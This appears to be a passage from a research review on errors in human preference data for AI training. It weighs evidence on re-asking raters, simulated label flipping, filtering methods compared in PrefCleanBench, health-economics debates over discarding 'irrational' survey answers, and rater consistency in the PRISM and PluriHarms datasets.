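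Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, which tested only the independence rule with 500 participants, is more worrying. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations and to fit its deliberately bad opposite in another 31%. Participants with below-average scores on a short reasoning test changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. Some people may follow whatever rule they are shown when they don't understand it well.

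Researchers can avoid this pressure by not mentioning the conflict. Benjamin and colleagues describe a study by Breig and Feldman in which people made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. A consistency measure with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.676 to 0.761. People therefore correct some inconsistencies without being told about them, but many remain.

Raters who are shown their old answers may also defend them instead of judging again, as participants in Wu's experiment did even with replies they had rejected. Asking for a fresh judgement without showing the old one avoids this, but then raters can't spot a mistake in their old answer.

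### Whether second answers are truer

The fall in cycles is weak evidence that the revised answers are more accurate. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so any student who agreed to rank the options removed the cycle, even by ranking them at random. The average number of cycles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session but was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second, so the students had not become much more consistent in their choices.

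A better test is whether people settle on the same answers each time. The students' initial choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time, and their final choices agreed 72.2% of the time. Most students had different sums of money in the second session, which could be a good reason to choose differently. Among those with the same sums, agreement was 72.5% for initial choices and 77.7% for final ones. If each answer has the same independent chance of being wrong, these figures imply error rates of about 16% and 13%. Reconsidering seems to help, but much less than the fall in cycles suggests.

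Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that the variance of students' response errors fell by about 70%. However, their model assumes that students have consistent preferences of a particular mathematical form. It counts every departure from that form as error, so an answer that a student changed just to be consistent would count as an improvement.

Researchers who study recommender systems instead test whether repeated ratings improve predictions. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, found a root-mean-square difference of 0.56 to 0.82 points between people's repeated ratings of the same films. In a follow-up, *Rate it Again* (2009), Amatriain and colleagues asked users to rate items a second time, used the answers to clean the data, and reported "very significant accuracy improvements" in the resulting predictions.

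According to the patent application, *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (2011), their program deletes a rating if the two answers differ by more than a set threshold. Otherwise, it keeps whichever answer is closer to the middle of the scale, without assuming that the second is the true one. With a threshold of one point, a 5 and a 4 become a 4 in either order, while a 5 followed by a 2 is deleted.

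So the user provides the evidence, but a fixed rule settles the conflict. The rule is cautious, because a middling rating has little influence on what the system recommends. It works less well when tastes change, because it discards the rating altogether if someone now loves a film they once disliked. The improvement in accuracy shows that asking again can reveal unreliable ratings, but it doesn't show that people's second ratings are better than their first.

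### The cost of asking again

Every repeated question uses time that a rater could spend on a new pair. If a fifth of answers are wrong, independently each time, and the options are nearly tied, asking about 2,000 pairs once gives as much information as 720 error-free answers. Asking about 1,000 pairs twice gives only as much as 529, because the two answers conflict on 320 of the pairs and cancel out. Even if raters then settled all 320 conflicts perfectly, the total would be 849, only slightly more than the 835 from asking all 2,320 questions about new pairs.

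Repeating questions just to find contradictions is therefore rarely worthwhile. But once a contradiction is found, asking the rater to settle it is more useful than asking about a new pair, if the settled answer is less likely to be wrong than an ordinary one. A user who re-orders a list has already revealed the contradiction, so the developer only has to ask the follow-up question.

This calculation assumes that the model can combine evidence from different pairs. Checking an old label is more valuable if the model has memorised that label. *Rate it Again* likewise concludes that asking users to re-rate an item can sometimes be more useful than asking them to rate a new one.

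Developers can also choose which answers to check. Amatriain and colleagues recommend checking very high and very low ratings first, even though middling ones are usually less consistent. Extreme ratings influence recommendations more, and errors in them add more to the usual measure of prediction error. The researchers also suggest repeating a few questions for everyone, then asking the least consistent users to re-rate more items.

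People can still have a lot to check. In each session, the returning Cornell students made 37 choices and then saw an average of about 19 screens about inconsistencies or cycles, plus another 21 about pairs that already agreed. A developer could leave out most of those last screens.

Long sessions may also make the answers worse. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version that charged participants $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, which is much less likely to be due to chance. Raters comparing long chatbot replies may tire even sooner, because they have to reread both replies to resolve a conflict.

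## What controlled comparisons show about removing data

Asking raters to settle every conflict in a dataset of hundreds of thousands of comparisons would cost too much, so most developers must choose between keeping doubtful labels and deleting them automatically. Researchers have tested this choice in two ways. Some deliberately reverse a portion of the labels and measure how much worse the resulting model is, which roughly indicates how much a perfect filter could improve a model. Others filter the dataset and compare the resulting model with one trained on all the data.

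### When reversed labels do little harm

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed a random share of the labels in four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of chatbot-arena votes. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data and concluded that performance held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy.

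Those percentages make the models look a little better than they are, because guessing alone is right half the time. Suppose a reward model's best accuracy is 70%. If it keeps 95.4% of that, it is right on 66.8% of pairs and has lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 78.9%, it is right on 55.2% and has lost about three quarters. The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. A version of the same model that already had chat training kept 92.7% on the same data.

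*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar test for reward models trained on graded answers such as "slightly better". When half of the training labels were random, accuracy on the RewardBench leaderboard fell from 84.3% to 75.7%, leaving about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing.

Reward models mostly serve to choose or train better replies, and here too one large study found that a modest amount of error changes little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. It judged 300 pairs of replies to each of 1,000 requests. The researchers trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, had each one pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to new requests, and scored the picks with the large model. With error-free labels, the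 improvement over an average reply followed

a + b √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation. The researchers then drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them, and the curve still explained 95.1%.

This result concerns only the shape of the curve, so noisy labels could lower every point on it without worsening the fit. The errors were also mild, since most errors under the Bradley–Terry formula fall on close pairs, where choosing the worse reply matters little. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels require more data for the errors to average out.

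The curve also rises very slowly. Suppose a fifth of the 300,000 labels are wrong at random. For near-tied pairs, that is like having 2.8 times less data, which on this curve loses about 14% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A perfect filter would leave 240,000 correct labels and reduce the loss to about 3%. So with this much data, a filter has little loss from random errors to recover, but accidentally deleting good labels also does little harm.

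### When they do more harm

Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, and randomly reversing labels shrinks the gaps between scores but rarely changes their order. Shen and colleagues found this pattern in all four datasets, and predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% as they reversed more labels. Some of this shift was an improvement because the original models were overconfident. For one model, the average difference between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they reversed 30% of the labels.

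Wu, whose participants rarely noticed swapped replies, measured the gaps on HH-RLHF. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and 33% for one with 2 billion. The models also relied more on length as the labels became less informative, with the correlation between score and length rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed.

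Smaller gaps between scores are not harmful in themselves. In the standard formula for the trained policy, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a developer can undo it by halving the penalty. The damage comes when gaps shrink unevenly or when a feature such as length dominates the scores. Pan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning then increases the damage, because it pushes the policy towards replies that the reward model scores too highly.

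Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half the labels reversed picked no better than chance, but its own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of replies grew, so those scores alone would not have revealed the failure. A reward model trained on the original labels evaluated the picks, so the result measures how well they agreed with that model's scores, which is not quite the same as their quality.

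Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, give the clearest figures on how noise affects the finished language model. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on real comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries or chatbot replies, and the reward model labelled the better one in each pair. The researchers introduced errors by reversing labels at random, drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, or adding random amounts to the scores before comparing them. They then trained the smaller model with DPO and counted how often the reward model scored its output after training above its output before training.

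When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it slightly worse at 50%. The three kinds of error did about the same harm at any given error rate. A stronger penalty for drifting did not help, and neither did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

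Gao and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of real preference data is wrong, based mostly on how often crowd workers and AI judges disagree with a reference label. If that is right, some datasets are close to the point where errors start to do serious harm. But a disagreement with a reference label is not always an error, so the true rates may be lower.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the true reward was a known formula. A small network learned the reward from 16,384 comparisons. In 10% to 80% of these, the researchers replaced the true preference probability with a random number between 40% and 60%. Regret, the true reward lost by following the network's choices, rose with the share of altered comparisons, and results varied more from run to run.

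Luo and colleagues take this as support for filtering out ambiguous comparisons, but they did not test filtering. At the 80% setting, a perfect filter would have left only about 3,300 comparisons. Without a network trained on those alone, we cannot tell how much of the regret came from the bad labels and how much from having so few good ones.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies started with different error rates. Gao and colleagues' labels contained no errors before they added some, because the reward model defined which labels were correct. Shen and colleagues added errors to datasets that already contained some. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a method for softly correcting labels, reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 unaltered UltraFeedback labels. If all the disputed labels were wrong, reversing a random 30%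 of the dataset would raise the error rate to only 39%, because some reversals would correct existing mistakes. Gao and colleagues' losses begin to accelerate at about that rate, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to.

Errors in the test labels also affect measured accuracy. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a fall in true accuracy looks half as large as it is. Gao and colleagues and Luo and colleagues tested against a known truth, whereas the held-out labels in a dataset such as HH-RLHF contain the same sorts of errors as the training labels. Test label errors can't fully explain the robustness, though, because Shen and colleagues also saw it on RewardBench, whose creators removed incorrect labels by hand.

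The type of error probably matters most. More data helps a reward model overcome random errors, but not a bias that raters share, such as always choosing the longer reply. If the same raters label the test set, the model can score 100% while repeating their mistakes.

Neither Gao and colleagues' three kinds of error nor Shen and colleagues' random reversals favour a particular sort of reply, so these experiments show how well training withstands carelessness but provide little evidence about bias. Real datasets contain errors that follow a pattern. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 55% of human labels in one dataset about a simulated robot hand contradicted the true reward, and 60% did in another. Careless raters should be wrong about half the time at worst, so these raters were probably judging by something other than the programmed reward. UltraFeedback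 once had a scoring bug, and according to Wu, correcting the ratings changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples. The bug was found months after the release, when someone read the data by hand.

Which labels are wrong may also matter, but the evidence appears to conflict. Wu reversed the 30% of HH-RLHF labels with the largest score gaps in one test and the 30% with the smallest in another. Reversing the large-gap labels left most of what the model had learned intact. Reversing the small-gap labels removed nearly all of it, and changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of pairs, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most of the learning signal. That is hard to reconcile with the score-gap study by Wang and colleagues, who improved their models by reversing the lowest-gap labels in the same dataset. Both could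 be right if Wu's smallest gaps were near zero and Wang and colleagues' lowest gaps were mostly well below zero.

### Deleting close pairs and breaking cycles

Gao and colleagues then tested removing data. For each pair, they used the reward model's scores to calculate the Bradley–Terry probability that the better output would win, and deleted pairs where this was below a threshold. A threshold of 80%, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39, removed more than half of the data. The trained model still improved at every error rate for two of the three kinds of error, but filtering did not help against random reversals. A threshold of 99% made results worse for every kind of error because too little data was left.

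This filter deletes close pairs regardless of their recorded labels. A filter that checked each label against the same reward model would have caught every reversal, because the correct labels came from that model. The failure against random reversals is therefore not evidence that label-checking filters would fail.

The random errors serve as a control because the filter ignores labels and so deletes the same pairs whichever kind of error the researchers added. Deleting those pairs left the error rate unchanged and brought no benefit when the errors were random, but it lowered the error rate and helped when the errors clustered in close pairs. In the summary data, when the Bradley–Terry formula was used to make 30% of labels wrong, each deleted pair had a 31% to 50% chance of being mislabelled, and each kept pair had less than a 31% chance. The improvement therefore came from cleaner labels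 rather than from a shorter training run or from clear pairs being better examples.

This is the best evidence that removing data can help when everything else is held fixed. It is also a best case, because the same reward model was used to define the true preferences, select the data to delete and evaluate the result, and no developer has a model that gives the true preferences.

Researchers can test removal without a reward model when judges compare the same replies repeatedly. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had AI judges compare ten answers to each question in pairs. Even GPT-4o produced at least one cycle on 64% of programming questions and 38% of mathematics questions, partly because ten answers contain 120 triples that could form one. The researchers deleted a low-weight set of comparisons to break the cycles,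 ranked each answer by how many others it beat directly or through a chain of wins, and picked the top one.

One comparison tested four single judges and a panel of three, each with and without the deletions, on five benchmarks. Deleting improved the score in all 25 cases, by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 points depending on the judge. The largest gain was on programming, where one judge's accuracy rose from 61% to 69%. Answers in code and mathematics are either right or wrong, so the benefit there does not depend on another model's preferences.

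Hu and colleagues also tried picking the answer with the most votes across all the panel's comparisons, which is essentially what a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all of them would choose. This averaged 53.7, compared with 56.1 for the panel after breaking cycles, a small gain from removal. The task was to choose among a few answers to one question, which is easier than training a reward model that has to generalise to new questions.

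### Thirteen methods on four datasets

The most direct test on ordinary preference data is PrefCleanBench, a benchmark Yeh and Li built to compare cleaning methods. They applied 13 methods to each of four datasets. For each cleaned dataset, they trained the language model Llama3-8B to imitate the preferred replies, then trained it further on the comparisons with DPO. A separate reward model scored the finished model's replies.

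Eight of the methods use GPT-4o, the score gap or the committee of six public reward models to find suspect labels, then remove or flip them. Two methods ignore the labels and keep only 6,000 requests, chosen to cover many topics or to differ in topic. The last three measure how much the request helps a language model predict the reply. They act on pairs where the preferred reply has an unsuitable value, or where the two replies' values differ least. The table gives the average reward.

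| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Lowest score gaps: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest score gaps: flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six models disagree: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
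| All six models disagree: flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Most of six disagree: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six disagree: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep requests with many topics | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep requests with varied topics | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Unsuitable preferred reply: remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Least different replies: remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
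| Least different replies: flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removal by majority vote had the highest average reward on all four datasets and was the only method that beat no cleaning on all of them. Of the 52 results for cleaned data, 30 were worse than the result for the same dataset without cleaning. On UltraFeedback, ten of the 13 methods did worse than no cleaning.

Yeh and Li recommend removing about 20% to 30% of the data, but their results for different removal rates are uneven. Removing the pairs with the lowest score gaps from UltraFeedback lowered the reward at every rate, from 3.99 at 10% to 3.73 at 40%. On HH-RLHF, the reward was 6.14 at 10%, 5.93 at 20%, 6.33 at 30% and 6.06 at 40%. There is no obvious reason for 20% to do worse than both 10% and 30%, so differences of a few tenths are probably due to chance. The main table also shows only one of the four rates for these methods,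 chosen after seeing the results, which gives them a small unfair advantage.

The two committee rules had opposite effects on PKU-SafeRLHF, even though the majority rule removes every label that the unanimous rule removes, plus others. Removing only the labels that all six models rejected cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing those that most of the models rejected raised it to 8.48. Scores from two other reward models showed the same contrast, so the trained models really were that different. The disputed labels that the unanimous rule keeps may have some unusual effect, or one training run may have gone badly. Yeh and Li do not report repeated runs, which would show how much results vary by chance.

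The evidence that majority-vote removal helps is stronger for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF than for UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li repeated the test with seven other training algorithms, and the reward rose in 26 of 28 cases. The worst exception was on HelpSteer2, where it fell from 6.92 to 4.31. They also tried four other language models. Removal helped all four on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it helped in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, one of them by 0.004. One possible reason is that these two datasets had fewer careless labels left to remove, since NVIDIA had already discarded many conflicting ratings from HelpSteer2, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 rather than crowd workers.

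Yeh and Li's other measure makes cleaning look better than it was because it counts wins and ties together. GPT-4o compared each cleaned model's replies with the uncleaned model's on 200 prompts. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts, each wins or ties on 65%. The cleaned model's share of wins and ties was above 50% in 45 of the 52 results, even though the average reward rose in only 22. Majority-vote removal scored 65% to 77%, give or take about six points. Without knowing how many ties there were, we can't tell how often the cleaned model was better.

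A different weakness of the reward scores is that reward models do both the filtering and the grading. Yeh and Li kept the grader out of the filtering committee and repeated the grading with two more reward models. Majority-vote removal beat no cleaning in seven of those eight comparisons. The exception was on UltraFeedback, where one grader, QRM, scored the uncleaned model above all 13 cleaned ones. But QRM also has a closely related model in the committee. If reward models share a bias towards certain replies, the committee will remove labels that conflict with that bias, and the grader will then give the resulting model a higher score. On HH-RLHF, human judges agreed well with GPT-4o, but this check covered only 50 examples.

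### Removing or flipping

PrefCleanBench includes five rules that can remove or flip the labels they flag. Across four datasets, removal gave the higher reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. This contradicts Wang and colleagues, who got better results from flipping, and the Skywork team, whose reward model improved when they added flipped labels.

On all four datasets, removing the labels that the majority rejected worked better than keeping or flipping them. If wrong labels were the only problem, removal should have come second. Suppose that all the flagged pairs are equally close and 70% of their labels are wrong. Keeping the labels teaches the model more wrong lessons than right ones, flipping them does the reverse, and removing them teaches it nothing, so removal should fall between the other two. If only 30% are wrong, keeping should do best and flipping worst, with removal still in between.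 Either the flagged labels were close to random, or something other than the labels was wrong with those comparisons.

Yeh and Li found signs of the second explanation. They read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept ones usually had a clear instruction or a specific question. Many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Chatbots tend to answer such prompts with generic or invented text. Flipping the label makes no sense in these cases, because neither reply is worth learning from. Some flagged labels were correct, so flipping them added errors.

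The training procedure probably makes flipping look even worse. Llama3-8B learned to imitate the preferred replies before it learned from the comparisons. Flipping a label therefore trains the model to imitate the reply the rater rejected, whereas removing the comparison leaves it imitating neither reply. Training only a reward model would avoid this problem, which may partly explain why the Skywork team found flips useful.

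Yeh and Li also offer an explanation for why the committee did better than GPT-4o alone, but a simple calculation contradicts it. They found that when the committee and GPT-4o disagreed, the replies being compared were usually of similar quality. They suggest that when both replies are harmful, a single judge keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee with mixed votes is more likely to remove it. But if each of six models votes at random, at least four of them will reject the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer such pairs than a single judge. The committee may well be better, but for some other reason.

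### The missing control

Removing data changes the mix of requests as well as the error rate. Because Yeh and Li trained each model for one pass through the data, a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps and less drift from the starting model. Removing the same number of comparisons at random and training again would separate these effects, but PrefCleanBench has no such run.

Two of its methods come close, because they choose requests by topic and ignore which reply the rater preferred, so they can't detect wrong labels. On HH-RLHF, they kept 6,000 requests from a training set of about 160,000 and raised the reward from 6.00 to 6.72 and 6.77, which is more than half of the improvement from majority-vote removal. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they achieved between a third and two fifths of the improvement from majority-vote removal. These gains may be due to good requests or to a much shorter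 training run. Either way, the improvement from majority-vote removal can't all be credited to removing wrong labels.

Shen and colleagues found that training on more of a dataset often did not improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. Training on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF produced better scores on that benchmark than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. If a random cut can leave a score unchanged or improve it, the same result from a filter is not evidence that the filter found any errors.

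Shen and colleagues did run this kind of control for another selection rule. They trained reward models only on pairs whose two replies had clearly different text, and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. The selected pairs often helped the smallest model, which had 350 million parameters. For models with a billion parameters or more, they were hardly better than the random samples.

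## Whether the removed judgements were errors

A filter can outperform removing the same number of judgements at random and still delete judgements that people meant. If a benchmark favours long replies, deleting the labels of the few raters who prefer short ones will raise the score. Health economists have argued about this problem since the early 2000s. They also fit utility models to people's choices and have often excluded respondents whose choices looked irrational.

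Their main tool is the discrete choice experiment. Respondents choose between hypothetical options, such as two medicines with different costs, benefits and side effects. Researchers then estimate a weight for each attribute, and an option's utility is the weighted sum of its attributes. With two options, the Bradley–Terry formula is usually used to calculate the chance of each choice. Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight on cost gives people's willingness to pay for that attribute.

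### Sensible reasons for failing a test

Many of these experiments include questions meant to catch careless respondents. In a dominance test, one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute, and anyone who picks the worse one fails. Respondents fail a repeated task if they answer the same question differently the second time. Researchers have also excluded people who always decide by a single attribute, such as price.

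Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, urged caution about these exclusions. Some deleted answers may be valid preferences, the remaining respondents may no longer be representative, and a smaller sample has less statistical power. Random-utility models may also be able to accommodate the suspect answers. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a 2021 tutorial, notes that changing one's answer to a repeated question does not violate random utility theory, and that health researchers have no agreed way of handling respondents who do so.

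A respondent can fail a dominance test by making an assumption about something the survey left out. Rezaei and Patterson (2015), in *Detecting, Non-Transitive, Inconsistent Responses in Discrete Choice Experiments*, give the example of a survey that lists prices but not quality. Someone who expects the more expensive option to be of higher quality may choose it even though it is worse on the listed attributes.

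Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, asked people to think aloud while choosing, and found that the standard tests classed participants as irrational even when their spoken reasons were sensible. Some participants assumed that a more expensive medical test would be of higher quality. Others seemed to ignore most of the attributes because one mattered a great deal to them, not to save effort.

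The tests are also poor at separating careless people from careful ones. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, a 2012 Australian study, 23% of respondents changed their choice when a task was repeated. If a tenth of all respondents had tossed a coin between two options, half of them would have switched, which accounts for only 5 of the 23 percentage points. Excluding everyone who switched would then remove more than three other people for each coin-tosser removed, and half of the coin-tossers would stay in the data.

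*The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* (2022) compared both tests with a statistical alternative, the root likelihood test, in four new experiments. The root likelihood test measures how well a fitted model predicts each respondent's choices, so it needs no extra questions. It did considerably better in all but one scenario. However, as with the score gap, people with unusual but steady preferences can look careless unless the model has separate weights for each person and enough answers to estimate them.

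### Estimates with and without the suspect answers

Excluding respondents sometimes makes little difference. The Australian researchers refitted their model without the 9% of respondents who had failed a test similar to the dominance test, and the estimates did not change. Leaving out those who had failed the repeated task did not change the relative size of the estimates either, so they kept everyone. *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, also from 2012, reports that between 3% and 8% of the students in each profession chose a job that was worse on the listed attributes. Its researchers kept these students because they might have been following legitimate decision rules.

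Rezaei and Patterson got larger effects by deleting individual answers that contradicted a person's other answers. For example, if a shipper accepts a 10% higher price for a small gain in reliability, they should not refuse the same price for a larger gain. They applied this rule to 393 shippers who had each chosen between freight carriers 18 times. Removing the most inconsistent 4.4% of answers raised the model's fit from 0.24 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. In a study of pedestrians' preferences between roundabouts, removing 6.4% raised the fit from 0.37 to 0.47.

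The deletions also changed what the shippers seemed to want. Most weights grew by about a fifth to a quarter, which alone would barely change willingness to pay. But the weight on security risk grew to 2.6 times its original size, so estimated willingness to pay for security more than doubled.

Rezaei and Patterson take the better fit as a reason to remove inconsistent answers. But deleting surprising answers improves the fit to the remaining ones even when none of the deleted answers was a mistake. Suppose that A's utility exceeds B's by 1, and that 73 of 100 answers favour A and 27 favour B, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Deleting ten of the 27 raises the fit from 0.16 to 0.30 and inflates the estimated gap from 1.0 to 1.5. The improvement would be evidence of errors only if the new model also predicted unfiltered answers better.

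Bush, Colombo and Hanley (2009), in *Should all choices count?*, used people's own statements to identify doubtful choices. Eco-tourists in Rwanda stated the most they would pay, and some then chose options that cost more. Editing these choices to respect the stated limits appreciably changed estimated willingness to pay. Using people's own limits seems fairer than imposing a researcher's idea of rationality, but it assumes that the limit was right and the choice wrong. A tourist may have named a limit before considering what the money would buy. Bush and colleagues found the method useful but could not fully explain why people exceeded their limits.

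### Answers with no preference behind them

Removing a judgement discards no real preference if the person had none. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is true of many judgements of chatbot replies. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. Converse used the term "non-attitudes" for answers from people who have no opinion but answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

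Other answers are constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, someone may judge a treatment differently when told its survival rate is 90% than when told its mortality rate is 10%, although the two mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues add a third kind, measurement artefacts, which come from misreading or misunderstanding the task. They recommend using an answer as it stands only if it reflects a genuine preference.

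In PRISM, an earlier study of the PRISM-X participants, people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. A search for contradictory scores found 136 pairs in which the same person had judged two very similar prompts and given scores at least 15 points apart. These were about 20% of the similar pairs and came from 103 raters.

Many of these pairs are not contradictions, because a rater can reasonably give different replies different scores. The prompts were identical in 135 pairs, but the replies were also identical in only 65 of those. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore based their classification on the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were the same.

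| Kind of response | Example | Scores from one rater | Share of the 44 cases | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A normal greeting in answer to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Remove or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 32% | Ask in a better way |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen raters |
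| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 | 2% | Keep |

The shares depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they could not imagine a stable preference about such content. But PRISM participants often scored several chatbots' replies side by side, so a participant could have scored the same greeting 100 next to worse replies and 10 next to better ones. The 44 cases also cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

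Even when a rater has no real preference, the judgement is not always worth deleting. If many raters choose between two greetings at random, a utility model will correctly give the greetings nearly equal scores. The case for removal is stronger when each pair has only one label or the prompt is poor.

Asking better questions is the recommended treatment for constructed preferences, but it can also change people's answers. According to *Guidance or Misdirection?*, a 2026 paper on health surveys, practice questions and extra time to think can shift measured preferences as well as reduce errors.

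### Similar prompts are not repeated prompts

The second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer each of 150 prompts, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts. In at least one of those pairs, 91 of the 100 raters scored the two prompts 15 or more points apart.

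Two similar prompts may deserve different scores. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and used at most two versions of each. Two similar prompts may therefore be versions of one request, written to differ in how harmful they are. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the seven pairs differed in a way that should affect the rating.

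The researchers considered the other three pairs equivalent, but 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to raise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. This looks like a slip or a strong reaction to wording. But the average ratings of these two prompts also differed, at 80 and 65, while the averages within each of the other two pairs were almost the same. Apparently, raters either saw a difference in meaning that the researchers did not, or reacted to the wording in the same way.

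Without repeated prompts, nobody can tell how much of the 16.7% comes from wording. If each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, two ratings of the same prompt would differ by more than 30 points about 16% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains the differences, because Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed at least one of three attention checks. That screening catches people who are careless throughout, but someone whose attention lapses on one prompt in ten would pass all three checks 73% of the time.

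### A strict half and a lenient half

Removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms leaves a stricter set of ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters in half by consistency, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

They also repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their more detailed results, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the inconsistent half voted. The two counts add up to 18.7% of the prompts, so the reported figure probably combines them.

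Supporters of removal can argue that unreliable raters had been making harmful requests look acceptable, while opponents can argue that the filter removed lenient people and kept strict ones. The same numbers fit both accounts, because a changed verdict shows that the choice of raters matters but not which verdict was right. Some close verdicts would also change if only a random half of the raters voted, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many.

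The way they measured consistency favours the opponents. For this result, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, instead of using the 15-point differences between similar prompts. They then divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A low ratio counts as consistent.

But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. Suppose one rater gives five prompts on a theme 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the ratio of the variance within the theme to that of random sets is 0.02 for the first rater and 0.8 for the second. The second rater counts as far less consistent, although both put the prompts in a similar order and both might give the same ratings next week. A lenient rater who reserves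 high scores for the worst prompts will tend to get a high ratio, which may explain much of the strong correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm rating.

The inconsistent raters did not differ much from the others in age, education, politics or other recorded traits. However, Li and colleagues found that such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in the harm ratings, so a filter could remove most of the lenient raters without changing the demographic mix.

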